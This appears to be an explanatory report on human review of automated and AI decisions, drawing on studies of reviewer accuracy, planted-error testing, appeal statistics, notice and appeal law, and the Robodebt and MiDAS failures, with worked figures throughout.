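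Participants also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the model rated it as certain to be true than when the model's rating was most uncertain. Their main problem, however, was overconfidence in their own opinions. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, whereas giving the model's estimate its proper weight would have added only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, trusted the AI too little but were not overconfident in themselves. Training that tells reviewers only to trust the machine more, or only to trust it less, could therefore address the wrong mistake.

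The best division of statements between people and the model changes when the model improves. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, got 86.4 percent of a sample of the statements right on its own with web search. The best division would send 13.9 percent of statements to people and raise accuracy only to 86.7 percent. If people saw the new model's estimates and made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0 percent. The figures involving people are calculated from how the 2024 participants responded to advice, so they don't account for people learning to trust a better model. The model's own accuracy is probably higher than 86.4 percent, because 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

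Where the law lets the machine decide, organisations should reconsider which cases they refer to human reviewers when they adopt a new model, even if the old division of cases worked well.

### Rare errors

When errors are rare, people tend to miss them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images similar to luggage X-rays. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did.

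Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect among professionals in 2013. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast-screening service, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. Radiologists from the same service missed only 12 percent when they saw the same cases in a separate session where half the images showed cancer.

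This is a greater problem for sign-offs than for referrals. In the earlier example of the benefits agency, the machine is wrong on 1 percent of the 80,000 low-risk claims, so an official who had to sign off all of them would see about one error in every hundred claims. Among the claims the agency refers, the error rate is 25 percent, or one in four. Referral raises the share of difficult cases, which makes the work harder, but it also gives reviewers a good reason to expect mistakes.

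A sample audit has the same difficulty as a sign-off. Only 1.65 percent of the agency's machine-final cases are wrong, so auditors who search the machine's outcomes for faults will probably miss some. If they instead decide each claim afresh, without seeing the outcome, they have to judge whether the person qualifies rather than spot a rare error. A computer can then compare their answers with the machine's. This may not help if qualifying or failing to qualify is itself very rare.

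Checking a long series of outputs can also be discouraging. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches that used their expertise, such as looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or making sure it had graded borderline answers fairly. The workshops involved only four small groups and did not measure accuracy, but they suggest that people may lose interest when their only job is to confirm outputs.

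### Loss of skill

People may also become worse at the task if they rely on the machine. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four centres in Poland that had started using AI to detect polyps during colonoscopies. They included only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI. In the three months before the centres introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients.

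The decline happened quickly, and all 19 doctors were experienced. But the researchers did not assign patients or periods at random, so the study is a warning sign rather than proof that AI caused a loss of skill. The patients may have differed, and the centres carried out many more colonoscopies after introducing the AI, so tiredness could explain part of the fall.

A benefits reviewer who sees only exceptions faces a somewhat different risk. The reviewer still decides difficult claims but may forget what an ordinary one looks like, and new staff may never learn. An agency can reduce this risk by having reviewers regularly decide some ordinary claims without the machine, and the sample audit already provides such work. No study described here has tested whether this is enough.

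### The limits of laboratory tasks

Most of the experiments measure how well people do a short, unfamiliar task with a clear answer. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment chose applicants based on six facts and never found out whether they had chosen well. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants questioned whether an AI could rate an interview and asked for better guidance on when to override it. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, but an experiment without an employer can't measure how strong that pressure is.

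Laboratory studies leave out much of what could make working reviewers better, such as years of experience, colleagues to consult and the option of calling the claimant. They also leave out conditions that could make reviewers worse. A participant who checks 40 statements in an afternoon has no backlog and no manager counting completed files, and has not spent three years agreeing with a system that is usually right. We cannot tell in advance which differences matter more in a given office.

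Researchers often include many wrong recommendations to have enough errors to study, so participants may be more alert than reviewers who rarely see an error. On the other hand, the radiologists and the panel participants who disagreed with an accurate AI lost little by it, whereas an official may fear blame for an override that turns out badly.

The bail study avoids many of these problems because it covers real decisions by working judges. But the judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearings typically lasted less than five minutes. A benefits reviewer with 20 minutes and the claimant's documents might do better, so an agency has to find out how its own reviewers perform.

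### What an override rate can hide

Many deployers know how often their reviewers override the system, but the override rate doesn't measure how well reviewers catch its errors. Suppose two teams each review the agency's 8,000 high-risk claims, 2,000 of which the machine got wrong, and each overrides 22 percent of the outcomes. The careful team mostly overrides wrong outcomes, while the other does no better than choosing at random.

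| | Careful team | Random team |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors corrected | 1,600 | 440 |
| Correct outcomes made wrong | 160 | 1,320 |
| Total overrides | 1,760 | 1,760 |
| Errors after review | 560 | 2,880 |

The random team ends with more than the 2,000 errors it started with. This resembles the case of the bail judges, in which skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates.

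A low override rate is just as hard to interpret, because it may mean that the machine is accurate, that reviewers aren't reading the files, or that they are afraid to disagree. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it was right or feel unqualified to challenge it. A recommendation can also make one choice safer for the person deciding. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright argues that recommendations change how risky certain decisions are for the judge.

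Changes in how often reviewers override an algorithm can also mislead, because fewer overrides don't necessarily mean better decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed.

*Risk Assessment as Policy* examined US immigration detention decisions after June 2017, when officers' risk assessment tool stopped recommending release for anyone. The tool recommended detention much more often, but officers were only slightly more likely to override those recommendations, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. Anyone monitoring only the override rate could have missed this drastic change in the tool.

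An override rate is still useful as a reason to investigate. If it suddenly drops to almost zero, or one reviewer's rate is far from that of colleagues with similar cases, someone should look at the files, because the rate alone does not show why.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Claims with known outcomes, recommended earlier for assessing reviewers, can also show how well the whole review process works. Airport security services use the same method when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tell screeners whether they spotted them. The mammogram study by Evans and colleagues was similar but gave no immediate feedback.

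The benefits agency could take old claims from audits and successful appeals, change the names and dates, and put them into the reviewers' usual queue with the machine's outcome attached. Some outcomes should be wrong and others right. The test then measures two things:

- the **catch rate**, which is the share of wrong outcomes that reviewers correct
- the **false override rate**, which is the share of right outcomes that they make wrong.

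In a year with 8,000 referrals, the agency might add 400 test claims, 100 of them with wrong outcomes. This keeps the error rate in the queue at 25 percent, so the test does not make reviewers more or less suspicious. At 20 minutes each, reviewing the test claims takes about 133 hours and costs 8,000 euros, or 5 percent of the cost of the real reviews. Preparing the test claims costs extra.

Suppose the reviewers correct 60 of the 100 wrong outcomes and spoil 15 of the 300 right ones. Their catch rate is 60 percent, with a margin of about 10 points either way, and their false override rate is 5 percent, with a margin of about 2.5 points. If *e* is the share of cases that the machine gets wrong, *k* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, review reduces the number of errors only when

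*ek* > (1 − *e*)*f*

With these results, review reduces errors only if the machine is wrong in more than about 7.7 percent of cases. On the 8,000 referred claims, the reviewers would correct 1,200 errors and add 300, cutting the total number of errors from 2,000 to 1,100. If they also had to sign off the 80,000 low-risk claims and performed at the same rates, they would correct 480 errors and add 3,960, raising the total for those claims from 800 to 4,280. Reviewers might make fewer false overrides on easy claims, so the agency should test them separately on those claims before deciding whether to require sign-off.

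The results are much less reliable for individual reviewers. If each of five reviewers gets 20 of the planted errors, a 60 percent catch rate has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points either way. Even the bail study, which averaged about 600 cases per judge, could not reliably measure how well each judge had done. The agency should use the test mainly to judge the review process, and collect results over several years before drawing conclusions about any one reviewer.

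Several mistakes can spoil the test:

- If planted errors are too obvious, the catch rate will be too high. Real errors that earlier reviewers missed make better test cases than invented ones.
- If reviewers can recognise test claims by an old form or a missing telephone number, they will take more care with them.
- If a test decision leaves the building, it may cancel a real person's benefit. The system has to intercept it before anyone sends a notice or makes a payment.
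- If the agency has never discovered a type of error, it can't plant one. It should also have skilled examiners re-decide a random sample of the real cases that reviewers have handled.

Reviewers should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which claims are tests. Telling them the right answer soon afterwards also lets them find out whether their decision was correct, which benefits reviewers in most offices seldom do. In later experiments on rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep looking carefully when targets became rare again.

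The agency should then break down the results by type of error. If reviewers correct nine in ten arithmetical slips but only three in ten cases where the machine ignored a claimant's letter, giving them more time for every claim may not help much. Putting the letter at the top of the file might help, and the agency could test this with the next round of planted errors.

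## Giving people notice, reasons and an appeal

Planted errors test how reviewers handle the cases that reach them. If the machine settles a claim alone, a person will see it only if an auditor happens to select it or the claimant challenges the outcome. For most of these claims, a challenge is the only realistic way to get a human review. The claimant has to learn that a machine made the decision, understand the reasons, ask for a person to review it, and live with the outcome until someone answers.

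### Learning that a machine decided

A rejected job applicant will probably assume that a recruiter read the application. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions when collecting their data, and again if they ask. The first notice is usually in a privacy policy that the applicant saw weeks earlier, and the GDPR does not expressly require the rejection letter to repeat it. Kela states in the decision itself that it was automated, which is more useful because the claimant learns this along with the outcome.

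The Colorado General Assembly requires a deployer to announce, before a decision, that it uses an AI system. A prominent public notice near the application form is enough. After an adverse outcome, the deployer must also inform the person concerned. In an example from the August draft rules of the Colorado Department of Law (2026), software picks 10 of 87 job applicants for interview, and each of the other 77 receives a notice.

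Patients refused health cover mostly fall outside these rules, because the Act largely exempts organisations covered by federal health-privacy law, including health insurers. California Insider reports that, since January 2026, a separate federal rule has required insurers to give specific reasons when they deny prior authorisation. A patient may learn why the insurer refused a treatment without learning whether software played a part.

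### Reasons that someone can dispute

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the credit company told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. The score it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

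An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK had not received enough information, but the city authority enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already done its duty. CK challenged that decision too, and the court hearing that challenge appointed an expert. The expert thought she should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

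The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must provide this explanation even if its system is complicated. The Court derived this standard from the purpose of the explanation, which is to let a person express a view on an automated decision and contest it.

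The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If she had in fact lived there for four, she would know what to correct. But she still would not know whether length of residence predicts unpaid phone bills. When a model has many inputs, a company could also give many different explanations of this kind, and it could choose the least embarrassing one. That choice is limited because the company must describe what it actually did. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain any difference between the favourable score it sent CK and the result it had used against her.

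A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. CK might therefore still not see everything. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. In Colorado, by contrast, a deployer may withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the person it is doing so.

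Colorado's August draft set a minimum level of detail for the reasons. A reference to "internal standards" was too vague, but "credit score and length of employment" was specific enough. The deployer had to disclose any score that was a principal reason and name any factor that led to automatic refusal, such as a credit score of 580. If information was missing, the notice had to list what the applicant should supply. These requirements help with plain mistakes. But an applicant told only that length of employment counted does not know whether two more months would have been enough, which the Court's suggestion would reveal.

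*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) argues that explanations are legally necessary for contesting a decision but insufficient without real human oversight and a right to challenge it. CK's case supports this, because few people would pursue a dispute over a 10-euro phone contract for as long as she did. More than five years passed between her victory in the Austrian court and the Court of Justice's judgment, which sent the matter back to Vienna.

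### Asking for a person in Colorado

The rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted in November set a deadline for each step, according to Staney:

| What the deployer must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Disclose the adverse outcome and the system's role | 30 days after the decision |
| Answer a request for further information | 15 days |
| Confirm a request for human review | 10 days |
| Complete the review | 45 days |

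Suppose an employer rejects an applicant on 1 February 2027 and uses all the time available. The disclosure arrives on 3 March. If the applicant asks for further information that day, the answer comes by 18 March, and a review requested at once could last until 2 May, 90 days after the rejection. The employer has probably filled the job by then. The same timetable is less of a problem for a loan, which the bank can still grant in May.

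An employer that misses a deadline may face no consequences. Applicants cannot sue under the Act, and Crenshaw reports that the attorney general's office plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

The adopted rules also specify when a deployer may decline a review as not "commercially reasonable", according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The employment law firm Littler considers the phrase a substantial limit on the right and warns that a parallel human process could make some automation not worth its cost. Ogletree, another firm that advises employers, asks whether reviews would be reasonable for hundreds or thousands of rejected applicants rather than fifteen.

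Only people who ask get a review, so the number of rejections overstates the burden. If an employer rejects 3,000 applicants and 10 percent ask, it has 300 reviews to do. At 20 minutes each and 60 dollars an hour, these take 100 hours and cost 6,000 dollars. If everyone asked, the cost would be 60,000 dollars. Small firms, which may be unable to afford that, seldom reject 3,000 people. An employer that wants to rely on the exception should first estimate how many people will ask for a review.

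### Whether the outcome applies in the meantime

A binding preliminary determination stays in force during a challenge unless a rule suspends it. Colorado's August draft would have required deployers to suspend an adverse outcome where possible while they corrected wrong data and, as Seyfarth notes, during a human review. The adopted wording may differ. Suspension helps people keep something they already have, such as a tenant whose lease is ending or a household about to lose an energy subsidy, but it does little for a rejected applicant.

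In American constitutional law, the leading case on whether a hearing must come first is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received disability benefits until officials concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that he was no longer disabled. They stopped the payments without an oral hearing, which he could have only afterwards. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

- **The private interest.** How much does the person stand to lose, and for how long?
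- **The risk of error.** How likely is the existing procedure to produce a wrong outcome, and how much would an extra safeguard help?
- **The government's interest.** What would the safeguard cost in money and administration?

Eldridge lost. The Court reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so recipients may have other income. Doctors' written reports usually settle the question, and Eldridge had been able to see the evidence and reply in writing before the payments stopped. If he won later, he would receive the missed payments. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited. This difference in need was less clear in Eldridge's own case. The dissent noted that he had lost his home to foreclosure, and a hearing decision took more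 than a year from the cut-off.

The private interest is the same whether software or an official stops a benefit, and the case for a prior hearing is strongest when the benefit pays for food and rent. The risk of error depends on the system. If it compares a recorded income with a limit, a letter inviting the claimant to correct the figure may prevent most mistakes. If it leaves out circumstances that have no field on the form, talking to an official before the benefit stops is much more valuable. Automation also weakens the government's argument about cost, because an agency that has saved thousands of hours of casework can spend some of that time on hearings. The test applies only to government bodies, so a private bank need not meet it.

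Suspending every decision under appeal also costs money. Suppose an agency's system stops 1,000 benefits of 600 euros a month, 100 of them wrongly, and appeals take six months. Sixty of the people wrongly cut off appeal, as do 140 whose benefits were stopped correctly. If payments stop at once, the 60 go without a total of 216,000 euros until they win. If payments continue during appeals, the agency pays 504,000 euros to people who were not entitled to it, and may never recover much of that. Deciding appeals in one month would cut these amounts to 36,000 and 84,000 euros, so faster appeals help whichever rule the agency chooses. The other 40 people wrongly cut off lose their benefits under either rule because they never appeal.

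### How often people appeal

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the form of Medicare that private insurers run. The health research organisation KFF analysed them in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). In 2024, insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7 percent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials (roughly 470,000), and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 percent of those (roughly 380,000). Nobody appealed the remaining denials, which numbered more than 3.6 million. These figures cover prior authorisation in general and do not separate denials in which software played a part.

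A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was careless. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. The patient's treatment is delayed whether or not the first decision was careless.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a reversal rate of 67 percent for 2025. This doesn't show a fall from 81 percent, because the newer figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests. Insurers now have to publish percentages but don't have to say how many appeals they received, so an insurer that reports reversing 0 percent may have rejected every appeal or received none.

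The reversal rate also depends on what happens after an insurer upholds its own denial. In Medicare Advantage, the case then goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Insurers reversed 47 percent of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care and 43 percent in the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, neither of which has this automatic step. The federal health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers examine the first appeal more closely.

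The inspector general also found that insurers differ widely in how often they refuse the same kind of care. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026), 19 Medicare Advantage organisations together denied 12 percent of requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, but individual insurers' denial rates ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent. Differences between patients or paperwork may explain part of the variation. A patient who receives a denial has no way of knowing that another insurer almost never denies such requests.

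#### The Lokken case

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in 2023 over care of this kind. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle and went to a nursing facility. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days, and his family then paid about $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died about a year later. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth relied on nH Predict instead of doctors' judgement. The program estimates how long a patient will need care. UnitedHealth says it guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions.

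In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. The Medicare appeals process can take months, which makes it little use to someone who needs therapy now. The judge excused the plaintiffs from completing it first, accepting at that stage that doing so might be futile and cause irreparable harm.

The complaint also alleges that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, because more than 90 percent of appealed denials are reversed, and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Those 200 appeals cannot establish an error rate for the 99,800 denials that nobody appealed.

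#### Online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people appeal when an online platform removes their post or suspends their account. The platform must state its reasons and say whether it used automated means. Users then have at least six months to complain to the platform, which must not decide complaints solely by automated means. The Act does not require the platform to restore a post in the meantime, so a user who wins a complaint about an election post may get it back only after the vote.

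Users can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform, but its decisions are not binding. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, reported in 2025 that more than three quarters of its decisions had gone against the platform. These included default decisions, which it made in the user's favour when the platform did not supply the disputed content. The figure therefore partly reflects platforms' failure to cooperate rather than errors in their moderation.

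### What a reversal rate can show

Suppose two agencies each refuse 10,000 claims. Each receives 75 appeals and reverses 60 of the refusals, a reversal rate of 80 percent.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly refused | 600 | 6,000 |
| Share of them who appeal successfully | 10% | 1% |
| Reversals | 60 | 60 |
| Failed appeals | 15 | 15 |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong refusals left in place | 540 | 5,940 |

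Agency A wrongly refused 6 percent of the claims and Agency B wrongly refused 60 percent, yet their appeal statistics are identical. The number of wrong refusals equals the number of reversals divided by the share of wrongly refused people who appeal successfully, but appeal records do not contain that share.

If every appeal reached the right result, between 9.3 and 97.8 percent of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 were wrong, because insurers reversed 9.3 percent of all denials on appeal and upheld 2.2 percent. Insurers reversed 80.7 percent of the denials that were appealed, but that does not make an overall error rate of 80 percent more likely than 20 percent. People with strong cases may be more willing to appeal, in which case the error rate is lower among denials that were not appealed. Sick or poor people with strong cases may give up, which would make that rate higher.

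Comparing reversal rates can also point to the wrong problem. The KFF figures for traditional Medicare in 2022 include three kinds of service:

| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |
| Ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Hospital outpatient care | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |

Decisions on medical equipment look worst when judged by how often appeals succeed, but ambulance decisions look worst when judged by the share of all denials reversed. The high success rate of equipment appeals may reflect many bad denials, or just a few determined patients with excellent cases. Ambulance companies may appeal more often because their requests cover repeated trips, so each denial costs them more.

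The parties in *Mathews v. Eldridge* disagreed about how to calculate the reversal rate for the same benefits system. Their figures ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 percent, depending on which decisions they counted. The Supreme Court considered such figures relevant but not decisive.

A reversal rate can still show that the people hearing appeals sometimes disagree with the original outcome. A sudden rise after a software update is a reason to look for a fault, provided the same kinds of people are appealing as before. The reasons for the reversals are usually more informative than the rate. If 40 of an agency's 60 reversals concern misread payslips, the agency knows to reopen other files that relied on payslips. To estimate how many refusals were wrong, the agency needs to audit a sample that includes refusals nobody appealed.

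### Whether appeals are enough

Relying on appeals for oversight has advantages. Claimants know their own circumstances and can supply facts that the system lacks. Reviewers spend their time on disputed outcomes instead of approving thousands of correct ones. Someone who does not appeal a refusal may agree with it. Britain's 2025 Act largely takes this approach for decisions that do not involve sensitive data.

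The argument holds only if people who are wrongly refused know they can appeal and are able to do so. In a 2023 KFF survey of insured adults, only about four in ten knew they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. In 2024, the share of denials that people appealed ranged from 1.6 percent at one Medicare Advantage insurer to 19.9 percent at another. Differences in how often people agreed with the insurer are unlikely to explain a twelvefold gap.

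Appeals can make a system less fair. Cook County in Illinois, which includes Chicago, used a computer model to value homes for property tax and let owners appeal. The Chicago Tribune's 2017 investigation *The Tax Divide* found that, even before appeals, the valuations were too high for cheap homes relative to expensive ones. Owners in wealthier areas appealed more often than the owners whose homes were most overvalued, so the reductions widened the gap, even though each one may have corrected a real error.

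Appeals are therefore essential for the individual but a poor way to supervise the system. Deployers can make appeals depend less on a person's persistence. Medicare Advantage is a good model, because a failed first appeal goes automatically to independent review without the patient having to file again. An agency could let claimants appeal by replying to the decision letter, and have staff phone people who are about to lose income they live on. When an appeal reveals a fault in the software, the agency should reopen similar cases, as it would after an audit.

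## Where responsibility fell when such systems failed

An agency that loses an appeal can repay one claimant and keep using the same faulty method on everyone else. Australia's welfare authorities did this for years under a scheme known as Robodebt. Courts and official inquiries have examined Robodebt and two other public failures: MiDAS, Michigan's system for finding unemployment fraud, and the Dutch childcare benefits affair. All three predate today's AI models. Robodebt and MiDAS ran largely on fixed rules, while the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past claims.

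### Robodebt

The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme, and the social services minister proposed it as a budget measure. It was meant to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023.

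The system compared the earnings people reported each fortnight with the yearly income in their tax records. If the two did not match and the person supplied no better evidence, it divided the yearly income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and then loses her job. For the rest of the year, she truthfully reports no earnings and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight.

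| Per fortnight, second half of the year | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights, averaging produces a debt of A$5,200 for someone who was entitled to every dollar they received. Averaging is accurate only for people whose pay hardly varies. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the Royal Commission, writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that such steady pay is unlikely for casual workers, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

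Before Robodebt, an official who found a mismatch between two records would normally have made enquiries, for example with the employer. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the mismatch, sometimes with payslips several years old, and if they could not, the averaged income figure stood. The agency no longer had to prove that a debt existed. Officials and ministers had approved the method, but in a typical case nobody worked out what the person had earned in each fortnight.

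#### How it ended

By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Tribunal members hearing individual appeals repeatedly rejected averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each decision applied only to the case being heard, and the tribunal did not publish these decisions. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, which published its rulings, but it accepted the losses and kept sending notices.

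In November 2019 the Australian government conceded a Federal Court case about one woman's debt and stopped raising debts from income averages alone. The law allowed a computer to decide that someone owed a debt, but not on the basis of averages alone. Catherine Holmes, the Royal Commissioner, called averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

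The Commonwealth government agreed in 2020 to repay A$751 million it had collected, plus A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. It also cancelled unpaid debts. The Royal Commission then revealed evidence that the people suing had not seen when they settled. They appealed against the settlement because they no longer thought it fair, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025).

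The government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the earlier A$112 million, and the Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments should go out between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, which could be twelve years after a debt from 2016.

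#### Findings against individuals

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. The NACC said it had no power to impose sanctions, Curtis reports in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. It later reversed that decision after its inspector found that the NACC's head had ties to one of the six and had not properly stood aside, according to *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared* in the Kyabram Free Press.

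In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The commission found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its investigation of the scheme in 2017. It cleared the other four people, including former prime minister Scott Morrison and former department head Kathryn Campbell, according to the welfare organisation ACOSS (2026). Morrison was the minister responsible when the scheme began, and SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission attributed his failure to notice misleading advice to the departments.

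Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution on these findings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that their key admissions cannot be used in criminal proceedings, and that the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that twelve current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct, but it could do little to those who had already left.

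Both officials were found corrupt for deceiving other people in government, not for sending anyone a false debt, and the NACC had no mandate to re-examine the scheme as a whole. Wilson's case also shows a weakness in outside oversight. An automated scheme needs an independent reviewer like the ombudsman, but the ombudsman depended on officials to describe the scheme honestly.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency adopted its automated system, MiDAS, after the 2008 recession, when it owed the federal government US$3.8 billion and an auditor had found that it was missing overpayments and failing to collect fraud penalties (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). From October 2013 to August 2015, the system could find a person guilty of fraud without an official reviewing the case.

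*Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeal ruling from the Sixth Circuit, describes the branching rules MiDAS followed to find fraud. When MiDAS flagged a claim, it sent the person a questionnaire. Certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to reply. The person then had 30 days to protest before the finding became final. Many people it flagged had stopped claiming benefits months or years earlier. The agency sent some of them only a general email telling them to check an online account.

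According to Bridge Michigan, MiDAS also averaged earnings from occasional work across a whole quarter, so some people appeared to have received wages and benefits at the same time.

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he had deliberately misled it and owed US$19,910. He protested on time through its website. In June 2015, with the matter unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. Three months later it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, declared its findings void and returned the money, as the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts.

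#### What the re-examination found

The best-known figure for MiDAS is an error rate of 93 percent. It comes from a first review of 22,427 cases, in which the state decided that 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the finished review, which covered everyone with a fraud penalty who had not appealed:

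| How the agency had made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 fraud findings were wrong, or 70 percent of those reviewed. In most of these cases the person had been overpaid but had not intended to defraud anyone. The usual description of MiDAS as 93 percent wrong is fair for the accusation of fraud, but it does not mean that 93 percent of the people owed nothing. The difference matters to the person because a fraud finding brings penalties on top of repayment.

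The second row is more useful to anyone designing a review. Findings that had passed through an investigator were wrong about half as often, but we can't credit the investigators with all of the difference, since the computer may have sent them cases where fraud was more likely. Even so, a second review found more than four in ten of their findings wrong.

Appeals had resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7 percent of the total. The other 93 percent, which included 44,000 wrong findings, were re-examined because lawyers sued, a member of Congress asked for an inquiry, and state and federal auditors criticised the system.

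#### Suing the state

Bauserman and two other men sued the agency in 2015. One of them lost his claim because he had filed more than six months after the state took his money. The agency argued that the other two could not recover damages. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against the agency by four votes to three, holding that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution gives enforcement of the right to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. Two dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test and refused damages under it.

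The ruling also makes the state liable for what its agents do, whether or not they were following official policy. A claimant therefore does not have to identify which manager, programmer or form-writer caused the error, which helps considerably when no official decided the case.

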